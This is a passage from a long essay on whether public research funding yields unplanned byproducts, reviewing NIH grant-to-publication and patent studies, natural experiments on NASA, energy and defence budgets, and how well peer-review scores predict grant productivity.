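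Meanwhile, civilian electronics caught up and in many areas moved ahead. In 1962 the American government bought virtually all the integrated circuits that American manufacturers produced. By 1968 its share had fallen below 40%, as computer makers and other civilian customers bought more. By the time Alic and colleagues were writing, the armed forces often had more to gain from civilian technology than civilian industry had to gain from military technology. Alic and colleagues recommended that the government directly support technologies with both military and civilian uses, instead of hoping that weapons research would produce them.

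A programme can also help a technology without discovering it, as happened with the integrated circuit. Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the circuits, and in the early years the government helped mainly by buying them at high prices while the manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. A research programme that has a small budget and doesn't need large quantities of any product can't help in this way.

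## Studies that compare grants with what they produced

NASA's magazine and Project Hindsight both traced useful results back to the research behind them, so neither could count the research that led to nothing useful. A funder's records make that count possible because they list each grant when it is awarded, before anyone knows how the work will turn out, and grants that produce nothing stay on the list. Anyone who follows every grant knows the total number of attempts and can work out what fraction of them yielded something outside their original aim.

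The largest studies of this kind use NIH's public database, which gives each grant's abstract and lists the papers that came out of it.

### How Aslan and colleagues matched papers to grants

Until 2008 NIH had no standard way of recording what a grant was about. At the request of Congress, it then began to assign categories to its grants. Some name diseases, such as malaria or breast cancer, and others name fields and methods, such as genetics or biomedical imaging. NIH does not categorise the resulting papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a computer program to do it:

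1. They gave the program 90% of the grant abstracts along with NIH's categories, so that it could learn which words go with which category.
2. They tested it on the other 10%. For each grant, they divided the number of categories that the program and NIH had in common by the number that either had used. If NIH had chosen "cancer" and "breast cancer" and the program added "clinical research", it scored two thirds. The best of 11 versions had a median score of 0.80.
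3. They ran that version on the abstracts of the papers from each grant.
4. They called a category "unexpected" if a paper had it and the grant did not.

The final sample contained 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016, worth $94.1 billion, and about 1.25 million grant-publication pairs.

| | All 283 categories | Similar categories merged into 32 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Publications with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
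| Average share of a publication's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| Publications with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

Aslan and colleagues merged categories because some, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", are nearly identical. Merging removes trivial changes of category, but it also hides some important ones. One of the 32 groups contains HIV, influenza, malaria, tuberculosis and emerging infectious diseases. A paper that applied a method from HIV vaccines to coronavirus vaccines might therefore not count as unexpected.

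Errors by the program don't fully explain the results. Aslan and colleagues estimated how often it wrongly assigned each category, then randomly deleted unexpected categories at those rates, 100 times. The 70% fell to 66%, and the 58% to 55%. They also asked two experts to assign standard disease codes to 38 grants and one paper from each, in scrambled order. The experts agreed with the program on 18 of the 19 papers where it had found a new disease. The experts also found a new disease in four of the 19 papers where the program had found none.

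A more serious problem is that the sample leaves out some failures. Aslan and colleagues dropped grants that had produced no publications, along with grants whose publications the program could not categorise reliably. This removed about 15% of the grants remaining at that point, and they don't say how many of the removed grants had no publications. The percentages also describe publications, so a grant with 40 papers counts 40 times as much as a grant with one, and "70% of publications" does not mean that 70% of grants produced something for another field.

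### One grant, two readings

Aslan and colleagues point out that both sides of the old argument about planning can use these results. To see why, suppose NIH funds a study of how diabetes damages blood vessels and assigns it to two categories, diabetes and cardiovascular disease. The researchers publish ten papers, which split in about the same proportions as the real papers.

| Papers | Categories |
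|---|---|
| 3 | Diabetes or cardiovascular disease, and nothing else |
| 6 | Diabetes, plus a new category such as kidney disease |
| 1 | Alzheimer's disease only |

Seven of the ten papers reached an area the grant had never mentioned, so a follower of Vannevar Bush would say it is naive to think that a diabetes budget buys only diabetes research. But nine of the ten were still about diabetes or blood vessels, and a follower of Senator Kilgore would say Congress got what it paid for. Both counts are correct, since six papers appear in both.

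The evidence favors Kilgore's side on the narrow question of whether a funder can steer research towards a topic, since only 13% of the real publications fell entirely outside their grant's categories. But Bush's claim was about where important discoveries come from. If the Alzheimer's paper led to a treatment and the other nine led to nothing, the table would look the same, but Bush would have been right about the grant that mattered.

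### When an unexpected category is no surprise

In this study, "unexpected" means only that a category is missing from the grant. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers, or others in their field, may have expected it. Kidney disease is a common complication of diabetes, so the six papers in the example would not surprise a specialist. The first of the four tests for a claimed byproduct is whether the result was unplanned, and most of the 70% has not been shown to pass it.

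Some features of the data probably inflate the figure. Only 171 of the categories name diseases. If a diabetes team starts using genetic tests in its third year, its papers may gain the category "genetics" without helping anyone who studies another disease.

Joint funding causes a subtler error. The 1.25 million pairs contain only about 716,000 different publications, so the average publication appears with roughly 1.75 grants. Suppose a diabetes grant and a kidney grant together pay for a study of kidney damage in diabetics. The paper appears in two pairs, and kidney disease counts as unexpected in the first and diabetes in the second, although everyone involved had planned to study both.

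Applicants may also describe their work strategically. Mark McKenna raised this possibility in 2015, when he reviewed an earlier study by Bhaven Sampat, who also worked on the study by Aslan and colleagues, for the online journal Jotwell. McKenna suggested that some researchers may apply to a particular disease institute simply because it has the money. A biologist who studies cell membranes might write a proposal about Alzheimer's disease, win the grant and then publish papers about membranes. The program would find unexpected categories in the papers even though the biologist had done what he intended.

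Other features of the study lower the figure. Aslan and colleagues looked only at papers that came directly from each grant, so they missed every case in which somebody else read a result and used it for a new purpose. Many of the most valuable byproducts arise that way. The chemists who developed heat-stable rubber, neon lamps and safety glass would have been easy to match with their own later work, but a record of Hilbert's publications would not include Turing's machine. Aslan and colleagues also missed new uses within a category, such as a cancer test that proves useful for a different purpose in cancer research. Nobody knows whether these omissions cancel out the errors that raise the figure.

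Even a real surprise may be worth very little, and a paper's category doesn't show its value. But Aslan and colleagues repeated their count for the most-cited 10%, 5% and 1% of publications, and the results changed by at most 1.4%. Papers with an unexpected category were therefore about as likely to become highly cited as papers without one. If Van Slyke was right about the importance of bypaths, and citations are a fair guide to importance, unexpected papers should have been much more common among the most cited.

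In a much larger study, covering millions of papers and patents, Hill, Yin and colleagues found that the impact of new research falls steeply the further researchers move from their own earlier work. They call this the "pivot penalty". It is compatible with the previous result, which measured distance from the topic of the grant. A researcher can leave that topic and still be working on something he has studied for years, as the membrane biologist was. The penalty applies when he moves into a subject that is new to him. This gives some reason to think that a side result will do more good if an expert in the other field picks it up than if its discoverer follows it there, although Hill and colleagues did not test this.

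### Which grants produced unexpected papers

Bush and Van Slyke expected basic research to depart further from its original plans than applied research. Aslan and colleagues tested this with regressions, which estimate how the result changes with one feature of a grant while holding the others fixed. One feature was whether the grant was awarded through a targeted call, in which an NIH institute sets aside money for a narrowly defined area and invites applications. Such calls often follow instructions from Congress, and the share of NIH grants awarded through them grew from 2% in 1985 to more than 25% in 2015. Sampat (2012), in *Mission-oriented biomedical research at the NIH*, describes "safety valve" mechanisms that let the agency occasionally aim research at particular diseases, and argues that they help explain the agency's political support.

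| Feature of the grant | Chance of any unexpected category | Share of categories that were unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a targeted call | +4.4 points | +3.5 points |
| Concerned a disease | No clear difference | −3.3 points |
| Involved clinical research | +2.6 points | −0.9 points |
| Was a standard project grant | −6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Each extra category on the grant | −1.7 points | −3.1 points |
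| Each extra year before publication | +0.9 points | +0.6 points |

The differences between basic and applied grants are small. A focus on disease lowered the unexpected share by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 40%. Bush expected a difference in this direction, but a funder who switched from disease research to basic research because of it would gain very little. Papers from clinical research were slightly more likely to contain something unexpected, but the unexpected part was slightly smaller.

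The result for targeted calls goes against Bush, since these grants were slightly more likely to lead to unexpected research. The gap shrank to 2.8 points when Aslan and colleagues allowed for broad types of grant, such as training fellowships and centre grants. The gap could come from the way people apply. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers found that NIH's targeted calls must offer scientists a substantial amount of money to make them change direction even slightly. A scientist who finds it hard to change topic has an incentive to stretch the description of his existing work to fit the call. His papers would then look unexpected even though he had never changed course. Targeted calls might also attract people from outside a field who bring other interests, and the regressions can't separate these explanations.

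The same doubt applies to the largest difference between types of grant in the table. Scientists usually propose their own topics for NIH's standard project grants, so Van Slyke's view implies that they should follow bypaths more often than other grant holders. Yet their papers were less likely to have an unexpected category. Scientists who choose their own project can also describe it accurately, so the lower figure may reflect better descriptions rather than less exploration.

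### What the regressions say about prediction

Together, the features, including the institute that funded the grant and the year it began, explained about 6% of the variation in whether a publication had any unexpected category. When categories were merged, they explained 9%.

The 6% figure makes the model much more useful for large groups of papers than for single papers. When the average rate is 70%, the model's predictions typically differ from it by √(0.057 × 0.70 × 0.30), or about 11 percentage points, so the model can distinguish a group of papers with a rate of around 60% from one with a rate of around 80%. It can't reliably identify which individual papers will contain something unexpected. A funder with thousands of grants can therefore forecast the overall rate fairly well, but the holder of a single grant learns almost nothing from the model. Bush had said much the same about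 useful results from basic research.

Among standard project grants alone, which are more alike, the model explained only 1.5% of the variation, or 2.7% with merged categories.

The model did better on the share of a paper's categories that were unexpected, explaining about 24% of the variation. Much of this comes from how categories are counted, because the more categories a grant has, the fewer are left for its papers to add. The number of categories on the grant correlates at −0.39 with the unexpected share, so on its own it would explain about 15% of the variation. A funder could lower the unexpected share by attaching more categories to each grant, without changing the research.

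These figures also don't rule out that someone could predict the surprises. The regressions used administrative facts such as a grant's size, type and topic, not the ideas in the proposal. Someone who read the proposal and knew the field might do better. The outcome was a change of topic, which may be much easier or harder to foresee than whether the new work will be useful.

### From papers to patents and drugs

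A paper is only an intermediate product, so Sampat tried to follow grants further. He began from the view that serendipity "is a hypothesis, not a fact", which he and Yaqub repeated at a conference in 2015. Many NIH institutes are responsible for particular diseases. Sampat compared each institute's diseases with those addressed by the papers it funded, the patents that cited those papers, and the drugs those patents covered.

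According to McKenna's Jotwell review, 50–60% of the papers fell outside the main disease area of the institute that funded them. Nearly half of the drugs were linked to a grant in another disease area. Azoulay and colleagues, who estimated the causal effect of NIH funding, also found that more than half of the resulting private patents were outside the original area.

The figure was lower for drugs resting on patents that NIH-funded researchers took out themselves, where the link between grant and drug was closer. About 30% of these drugs went back to basic grants with no disease focus. Of those that went back to a disease-focused grant, 23% were first approved for a different disease. This suggests that some of the other links are loose, because a company's patent may cite as background a paper the company didn't need, whereas researchers who patent their own discovery clearly used their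 own work. The 23% is probably the better guide to how often research on one disease turns into a drug for another, though McKenna notes that some institutes cover several diseases, which makes their intentions hard to judge.

These are all percentages of drugs, so they don't show how many grants led to a drug. Li, Azoulay and Sampat give that figure in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017). They checked almost every NIH grant from 1980 to 2007, a total of 365,380, for two kinds of link to patents. A link is direct if a patent acknowledges the grant, and indirect if a private company's patent cites a paper from the grant.

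| Share of grants | Direct link | Indirect link |
|---|---|---|
| Any patent | 8.4% | 31% |
| Patent on an approved drug | Under 1% | 5% |

This is the closest match in the medical records to the comparison between 20 programmes and 2,000. A collector of success stories could find more than 100,000 NIH grants with a link to a commercial patent, but more than two thirds of all the grants studied have no such link, and about 95% have none to an approved drug. The grants without a link may still have been useful, since Li and colleagues did not count trained researchers or papers that influenced a patent only through a later paper. But patent applicants cite papers partly for legal reasons, so a citation is weak evidence that an inventor learned anything from the paper.

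The indirect links outnumber the direct ones by almost four to one, so a university that counts only its own patents will miss most of the commercial use of its research. The same probably applies to any research group that judges its usefulness by what it has built itself.

Li and colleagues also compared basic with applied grants. Of the grants that concerned a disease, 35% produced research that a private patent later cited, compared with 30% of the rest. Grants for research on patients did no better than other grants, and targeted calls made little difference. Work on simple organisms such as viruses and bacteria that didn't focus on a disease was almost as likely to be linked to a patent as work on more complex animals. Research without a disease focus took longer to contribute to drug patents but kept contributing for longer, so an early evaluation would have underrated it.

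These results don't support the view that basic research is a luxury, or the claim, common among Bush's followers, that it is much more productive than applied research. They are also less precise than they look, because the labels depend heavily on the method. Li and colleagues classed half of their grants as disease-oriented, while Aslan and colleagues classed 82% of theirs that way. The two samples come from different years, but the agency's work probably didn't change that much.

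A patent link doesn't show that a benefit was unplanned. Li and colleagues count a cancer grant that leads to a paper cited by a cancer drug patent, although that would be an intended success rather than a byproduct. Their 31% figure therefore measures how often research proves useful to industry, whether or not the use was planned.

### Research on four diseases and on HIV

In *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* (2024), Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues examined 337,573 pairs of grants and publications for four diseases, using data from the world's largest biomedical funders. In most pairs, the publication concerned a different disease from the grant. How often this happened, and in which direction, varied between "rich" and "poor" diseases.

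When a charity funds research on a neglected disease and the results benefit another disease, somebody gains, but the charity's own patients may have got less than its supporters paid for. Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues conclude that more money for neglected diseases is necessary but may not be enough to bring research into line with health needs. Spillovers can be uneven, so a field that loses a lot of research effort to neighbouring fields may not get as much back.

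Yaqub, Coburn and Moore did a similar study of HIV funding in *Research-targeting, spillovers, and the direction of science* (2024). Coburn writes in *Why researchers change direction* (2025) that this study, the four-disease study and the one by Aslan and colleagues show that research in one area "leads to advances in another area more than half of the time". That is too strong for at least two of them, because Aslan and colleagues counted new categories in publications and the four-disease study counted publications about other diseases. Some of those publications were surely advances, but nobody checked how many.

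### Why researchers change direction

None of these studies recorded whether a project reached its goal, so they can't show whether failures leave more or fewer byproducts than successes. They also can't show why a publication differs from its grant. To find out, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers from various institutions and countries.

Almost all of them brought up serendipity, and several said failure was an important source of it. Some thought it was most common in curiosity-driven work, as Bush would have expected. But they also said researchers can design a project to make it more likely.

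Other changes had nothing to do with discovery. Several interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID-19. Under Aslan and colleagues' rules, the resulting papers would have counted as unexpected because the grant was for malaria research, but no malaria result had turned out to be useful for COVID-19. Reassigning skilled people can be very valuable in an emergency, and these cases support the finding from space and defence research that trained people are among the main things a programme leaves behind. This is a different kind of benefit from a theorem or a tool, because it depends on the programme's staff being available when they are needed.

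Many researchers who had changed direction said their funder had given them room to do so. One compared funders to trains, which can reach only the end of their track, and jeeps, which can explore the country on the way. The same freedom was in dispute in the 1960s, when Congressman Fountain wanted NIH to approve every change to a project. Researchers also credited collaborators, who brought data and skills from other fields. In work on diseases most common in poor countries, a shortage of laboratory supplies or trained staff could stop researchers from following up a promising result even when their funder had no objection.

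Twenty-one interviews can't establish how common each reason is, and people who enjoy talking about a change of direction may remember it as more fruitful than it was. Researchers also have an interest in telling funders to be flexible. To get better evidence, Coburn proposes an experiment in which funders support some researchers in the usual way and others on more flexible terms, encouraging the second group to follow their results wherever they lead. If the two groups were similar at the start, a difference in what they produced would be much better evidence about the value of flexibility than any comparison between existing grants.

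## Natural experiments on research budgets

Company patents cite research from almost a third of NIH's grants, but that doesn't show how many of those patents depended on NIH's money. Funders and companies both look for promising fields, so grants and patents could rise together even if the grants had no effect on patenting. Public money may also replace private money, as when the company in Jaffe's example took a grant for work it had mostly planned to do anyway.

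Assigning research money at random would show its counterfactual value, but funders rarely do that. Economists look for natural experiments, in which a budget rule or a political shock gives one field or place more money than a similar one for reasons unrelated to how promising its research is. If the two would otherwise have developed alike, any later difference between them is an effect of the money. That difference estimates the money's counterfactual value, averaged over all the work the extra money paid for, including the dead ends. A benefit that reaches both equally adds nothing to the difference, so the method misses it, which is a serious weakness for measuring byproducts.

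### A quirk in NIH's funding rules

The best medical example comes from the way NIH ranks applications, which Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, describe as follows:

1. About 180 committees, each responsible for a scientific topic such as cell signalling, score the applications on that topic, whatever disease they concern.
2. NIH turns each score into a rank within its committee.
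3. Each NIH institute, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, gathers its applications from all the committees. It funds them in order of rank until its money runs out.

Suppose the cell signalling committee receives two equally good proposals, one about cancer and one about heart disease, and ranks both at the 15th percentile, where lower is better. That year, many cancer researchers in other topics, such as behavioural genetics, happen to do well with their own committees. So the cancer institute's money runs out at the 14th percentile, while the heart institute's lasts until the 16th, and only the heart proposal gets a grant.

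Azoulay and colleagues used these accidents to compare research areas whose applications had similar scores but which received different amounts of "windfall" money from proposals near the cutoff. Each area was a combination of a disease, a scientific topic and a year. The comparison also controlled for anything that affected a whole disease or a whole topic in a given year, such as a larger budget for cancer.

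An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.3 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. To check whether public money had displaced private research, Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents on closely related subjects, including those that did not cite NIH's work. This total would not have risen if companies had cut back their own research to match.

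Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. An institute that spends another $10 million can therefore expect slightly more than one patent for its own disease and about as many for others. Earlier studies that looked only for results on the funded disease missed almost half of the effect.

Even so, a disproportionate share of the new patents clearly went to the disease the money was meant for, as Kilgore would have expected. If NIH could not steer research at all, an institute's own disease would get only its usual share of new patents, which would normally be far below half because NIH has 27 institutes and centres.

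As with the grant records, some of the patents for other diseases may have been intended, and many may be worth little. Because the windfalls went to proposals near the cutoff, the figure of 2.3 better indicates the effect of a modest change in NIH's budget than the value of its best grants.

### Energy grants and the Moon programme

Myers and Lanahan's *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (2022) concerns an Energy Department programme that funds research by small businesses. It estimates that an additional dollar of research earns society a return of 100–300%, according to Kantor and Whalley's working paper on the space race, *Moonshot* (2023). Just under half of the spillovers stayed in the recipients' area. The range is wide, and small energy companies may not resemble other recipients, but the geographical result suggests that looking for spillovers only near the funded laboratory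 could miss more than half of them.

Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied how NASA's spending on the Moon programme affected the American economy. At the programme's peak in 1966, NASA received 4.4% of the federal budget. The effect of this spending was hard to measure because NASA gave its contracts to the most capable companies it could find, and those companies might have grown quickly without them.

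NASA may have chosen technologies in which American companies had good prospects, so Kantor and Whalley used the Soviet Union's choices instead. Soviet engineers had to solve the same problems of spaceflight but had no reason to favor those technologies. Kantor and Whalley compared the technical terms in the CIA's regular estimates of Soviet space capabilities, since declassified, with the text of American patents from before 1958. This showed which industries in which counties had been working on similar technology before the space race began.

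They then asked whether these industries grew faster after 1958 than the same industries in counties with less relevant experience. To remove the effect of other changes in those counties, they subtracted the corresponding difference for industries that did little space work. Their data covered manufacturing in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Before the space race, the counties best suited to space work had grown no faster than the rest, which supports the comparison.

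Kantor and Whalley conclude in *Moonshot* (2025), the published version, that the programme had "only modest economic effects". In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), they said that employment, capital and value added (the value of what a company makes minus the materials and services it buys) grew by about 35–50% in the favoured industries relative to others. But companies in these industries hired more people and bought more machines without becoming noticeably more productive. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, so the technology doesn't seem to have needed more time to spread.

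They also estimated that the space race had a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3, meaning that each dollar of government spending added about 30 cents of output. Kantor's employer, Florida State University, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. In the working paper, they had estimated 1.6, close to the 1.8 they took as typical of local spending. Such a large revision suggests that the multiplier depends heavily on the method of calculation, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. The finding of no measurable productivity gain is more reliable because it appears in both versions.

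Kantor's explanation is that the Moon programme combined existing ideas and sped up their development, but added little new knowledge. That would put most of the contractors' work in Stokes's Edison quadrant. The explanation also fits the German patent study that found very few spinoffs from highly specialised space projects.

The study leaves out some of the places where byproducts seem most likely. It covers manufacturers that held NASA contracts, but not NASA's own research centres or the universities it funded, which may have done more basic research. It also misses benefits to service industries and to other countries. Fossum's camera sensor would not have counted, because it came from a university-run NASA laboratory and reached phones only after the period the data cover.

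### Seventy years of federal budgets

A study of the whole country can pick up benefits wherever they appear. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, which they revised in December 2025, tried to estimate what happens to American productivity after Congress changes the research budget:

1. They recorded the research money that Congress approved for the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, NIH and the National Science Foundation from 1947 to 2019.
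2. They picked out 257 large changes, meaning a rise of at least 5% or a fall of at least 2.5% in a year after inflation. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress had made each one.
3. They set aside 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for NIH in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as reaching the Moon or reducing deaths from cancer.
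4. They estimated how far productivity departed from its expected path in each quarter over the next 15 years.

They measured budgets by their effect on the government's "research capital", the accumulated value of past research after allowing for obsolescence. When a nondefence budget increase raised this stock by 1%, total factor productivity barely changed for several years. It then rose gradually, and was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. The effect was statistically clear from about the eighth year.

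Other changes came in a plausible order. The number of researchers rose three to eight years after the budget increase, valuable patents became more common from about the seventh year, and new doctorates in science and engineering peaked after about ten. The delay is similar to the nine years that the Project Hindsight teams found between directed basic research and its use in a weapon.

Some of the productivity gain came from the additional schools, universities and roads that state and local governments built after these budget increases. Excluding the estimated effect of this construction, a 1% increase in research capital raised productivity by about 0.11%.

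The rate of return follows from the size of the stock. Government research capital averaged about 6% of GDP, so adding 1% to it costs about 0.06% of GDP. Output then rises by 0.11% of GDP a year:

0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.8

A dollar of research capital therefore adds about $1.80 to output in each year the government maintains it. The more reliable estimates of the return range from 140% to 210%. Subtracting depreciation, since research goes out of date, lowers these returns by about 16 percentage points. A different way of weighting the early years, which Fieldhouse and Mertens consider less accurate, gives 85–140%. All of these returns are well above the 55% that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated for private research.

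Congress may sometimes increase a research budget because a field looks ready for a breakthrough. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* gives the example of Sputnik, which alarmed Americans but also showed that spaceflight was possible. Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to account for this by including share prices in high technology, manufacturing and health, which should rise when investors expect breakthroughs. This helps, though investors may lack information that scientists have.

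A harder problem to fix is that Fieldhouse and Mertens had only one country to study and a few very large swings in its budget. They repeated the estimate many times, leaving out a different five-year period each time. The result usually held, but it was only marginally significant without the years around 1960. Chase's old estimate of NASA's returns had a worse form of the same weakness. Fieldhouse and Mertens's result is much more credible because they had 74 years of data, but much of its precision still comes from the space race.

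The 140–210% return estimate also combines byproducts with intended results. A company's productivity gain from the Moon programme is a byproduct, whereas cheaper electricity from an energy project is what Congress paid for. Productivity figures also leave out NIH's main goal, which is longer and healthier lives. The estimate is therefore good evidence that public research is worth the money, but it can't show how much of the return was unplanned.

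### Defence and wartime research

Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish whether defence research raised or lowered productivity in the long run. Productivity rose between two and eight years after an increase in the defence research budget, then fell back. Their estimates of the effect of a 1% increase in research capital ranged from −0.13% to 0.20%, with wide margins of error.

They suggest several reasons why the benefits might be smaller than for other research. Secrecy keeps results from people who could use them, as Polanyi's jigsaw analogy would predict. Defence money also goes mostly to development. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar pays for developing products, while up to 32 cents of each extra nondefence dollar goes to basic research. Or the civilian benefits may take more than 15 years to arrive. They can't separate these explanations with their data, and their estimate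 is too imprecise to show that the benefits are absent.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen's *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025) gives a more positive answer, using data from several rich countries instead of one. Military budgets usually change for military reasons, and the changes affect some industries much more than others. According to Azoulay and colleagues, an earlier version used the shocks to defence research at the end of the Cold War. Clancy reports that a permanent 1% increase in an industry's defence research was associated with a long-run productivity gain of 0.08%.

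This is lower than the 0.2% for nondefence research, though the two figures measure slightly different things. Clancy also warns that the 0.08% may include some effect of civilian research, because countries that spend more on defence research tend to spend more on civilian research too. Fieldhouse and Mertens found the same pattern in America, where nondefence research capital rose by up to 93 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital. Still, their own results don't rule out a modest benefit from defence research.

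Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023) examines earlier research, from the Second World War, much of which Vannevar Bush oversaw. It finds that wartime research programmes contributed to the growth of technology clusters after the war and encouraged innovation over the long term. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not have detected this because their data begin in 1948, but they accept that wartime research may explain some of the rapid productivity growth of the 1950s.

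A cluster can grow without the whole country gaining. Kantor and Whalley found that inventors moved towards places suited to space work, so other places lost them. A study that compares regions can overstate the national benefit if people move to the funded regions, and understate it if knowledge spreads from those regions to others.

### Why the Moon programme looks better in national data

Most of the money in the nondefence budget increases that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied went to NASA. If research of this kind returns 140–210%, the Moon programme should have had a noticeable effect on productivity, but Kantor and Whalley couldn't find one.

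| | Kantor and Whalley | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Counties suited to space work against other counties | The country against its own expected path |
| Money | NASA's contracts with manufacturers | Nondefence research budgets, including all of NASA's |
| Where they looked for gains | Manufacturing in large urban counties | The whole business sector |
| Period | 1947–1992 | 1948–2021 |
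| Effect on productivity | None detected | About 0.2% for each 1% of research capital |

Part of the contrast arises because the two numbers measure different things. The multiplier of 0.3 is the extra local output per dollar NASA spent. The 140–210% figure is the extra annual national output per dollar of research capital. Spending could do little for a contractor's county and still produce knowledge of great value to the country. Only the two productivity results conflict directly.

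To check whether NIH and the other agencies had produced all the gains, Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated their estimate without NASA's budget, and then with NASA's budget alone. Productivity rose by about 0.2% in both cases, although NASA's effect took longer to appear. Both increases were statistically significant at long horizons.

The estimate for NASA alone is less reliable than it may appear, because it relies heavily on the rise and fall of one agency's budget at a time when much else was changing. The economist John Fernald has argued, for example, that road construction in the late 1950s and 1960s gave American productivity a large boost that could not be repeated. The 0.2% also includes the effect of the schools and roads that state and local governments built after the budget increases. For nondefence research as a whole, allowing for that construction lowers the estimated effect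 from 0.15% to 0.11%. Fieldhouse and Mertens do not report a corresponding figure for NASA.

The difference between local and national effects could explain more. Suppose NASA's research raised productivity by 3% everywhere. Kantor and Whalley would subtract the 3% in other counties from the 3% in the counties suited to space work and get zero. Technical reports and engineers can both travel, so their comparison probably missed some of the benefit.

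It is harder to believe that all of the benefit from NASA's work spread beyond the areas near its contractors. Just under half of the spillovers from the energy grants stayed local, and if a similar share of a large benefit from NASA had done so, it should have been visible there. Kantor and Whalley also tested whether counties gained from space work in the places they traded with, and found effects close to zero. When they compared national totals, the industries that worked for NASA had grown but had not become more productive. Any large gain must therefore have spread to other industries as well as other places. Slow diffusion isn't a good explanation either, because their data continue for 23 years after the Moon landing.

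NASA's benefits may also have come through work that Kantor and Whalley did not examine. Private contractors supplied about 90% of the people working for NASA in 1965, and universities 1.7%. But the contractors were mostly building spacecraft, and a small amount of basic research may have been more useful to others. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that nondefence budget increases had their most lasting effect on research at universities and government laboratories. The increases were also followed by growth in the number of scientists and engineers, who could work in any industry anywhere in the country. This would fit the survey of European space contractors, who credited a larger share of their benefits to skilled people than to new technology.

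Other national evidence supports Fieldhouse and Mertens. Corrado et al. (2023), in *Space exploration and economic growth*, estimate that space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised American GDP by an average of 2.2% after 20 years. But this estimate also covers the whole economy over the same unusual decades, so it is weaker support than agreement from a different kind of study would be. Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, used government-funded patents owned by private companies. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that the spillovers in that study were largest for NIH and the National Science Foundation, followed by the Energy Department and NASA.

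The case for high returns to nondefence research in general does not depend on the NASA evidence. The estimate is much the same without NASA, though less precise, and the NIH study used an entirely different method and found benefits outside the funded field. The claim that the Moon programme itself made the country much more productive is weaker. It relies on national data from a period when many other things changed, and the most detailed study of the contractors found no sign of such an effect.

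Whalley advises judging a mission-oriented programme mainly by how much people value completing the mission. If the astronauts had never reached the Moon, the gains that he and Kantor could find in the contractors' counties would have been worth much less than the Moon programme cost.

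## Tests of whether research payoffs can be predicted

The natural experiments measured what research had returned after a government paid for it. A funder has to choose beforehand, and might try to make any of four forecasts, each harder than the one before:

1. A large portfolio of projects will yield some byproducts.
2. Particular fields will gain from them.
3. A particular project will produce one.
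4. That byproduct will be worth a certain amount.

A funder as large as NIH can safely predict that its portfolio will yield some byproducts, given how often its grants have led to patents for other diseases. It can predict much less about individual projects, since a grant's size, type and topic poorly predict whether its papers will contain anything unexpected.

*Economic Impact of Large Public Programs* (Ginzberg, Kuhn and colleagues, 1976) offers a rule for predicting which fields will gain from a public programme. Ginzberg and colleagues studied NASA's effects at the agency's request and concluded that these "are not due to serendipity". They thought the effect on a field depended mostly on how much a programme spent there compared with the field's existing funding. Astronomy received less than 5% of NASA's budget, but this was a large sum for astronomers and brought them new instruments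 and colleagues. The same sum would hardly have affected a large industry. The rule is plausible, but it rests on a handful of case studies and covers only fields that a programme pays for, so it would not have predicted the use of NASA's camera sensor in mobile phones.

### How well reviewers predict the value of grants

In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined how well experts predict the ordinary value of a grant, which is useful to know before asking whether they can foresee byproducts. For more than 130,000 project grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008, they compared each proposal's percentile rank, where lower is better, with the publications, citations and patents that followed.

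Li and Agha found that a peer-review score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. They had allowed for the field, the year and the applicant's previous publications, grants and institution, so the reviewers were not just rewarding famous names. Lars Lefgren, an economist who was not involved, told Science News, in *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

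A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

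Fang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the range of scores. Li and Agha included grants ranked worse than the 40th percentile, and reviewers may be able to tell poor proposals from good ones without being able to rank the good ones. That is probably part of the answer, but the two results are also closer than they look. In Fang and colleagues' own sample, a score one point worse was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so a score ten points worse would mean 96 fewer, about a third of the average of 291 for all the grants. The true difference may be smaller, because they did not adjust for the year of the grant, but there is no sign here that scores stop mattering among good proposals.

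The larger difference is that Li and Agha reported an average, while Fang and colleagues asked how well a score picks out individual grants. Citations per grant in the full sample had a standard deviation of 574. Before allowing for the applicant's record, a score ten points worse lowered citations by about 19%, or 54. The share of variation that such a difference explains is roughly:

(54 ÷ 574)² ≈ 0.9%

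Even in Li and Agha's sample, scores would explain only about 1% of the variation in citations. Like a grant's other features, scores are much more useful for large groups of grants than for single ones.

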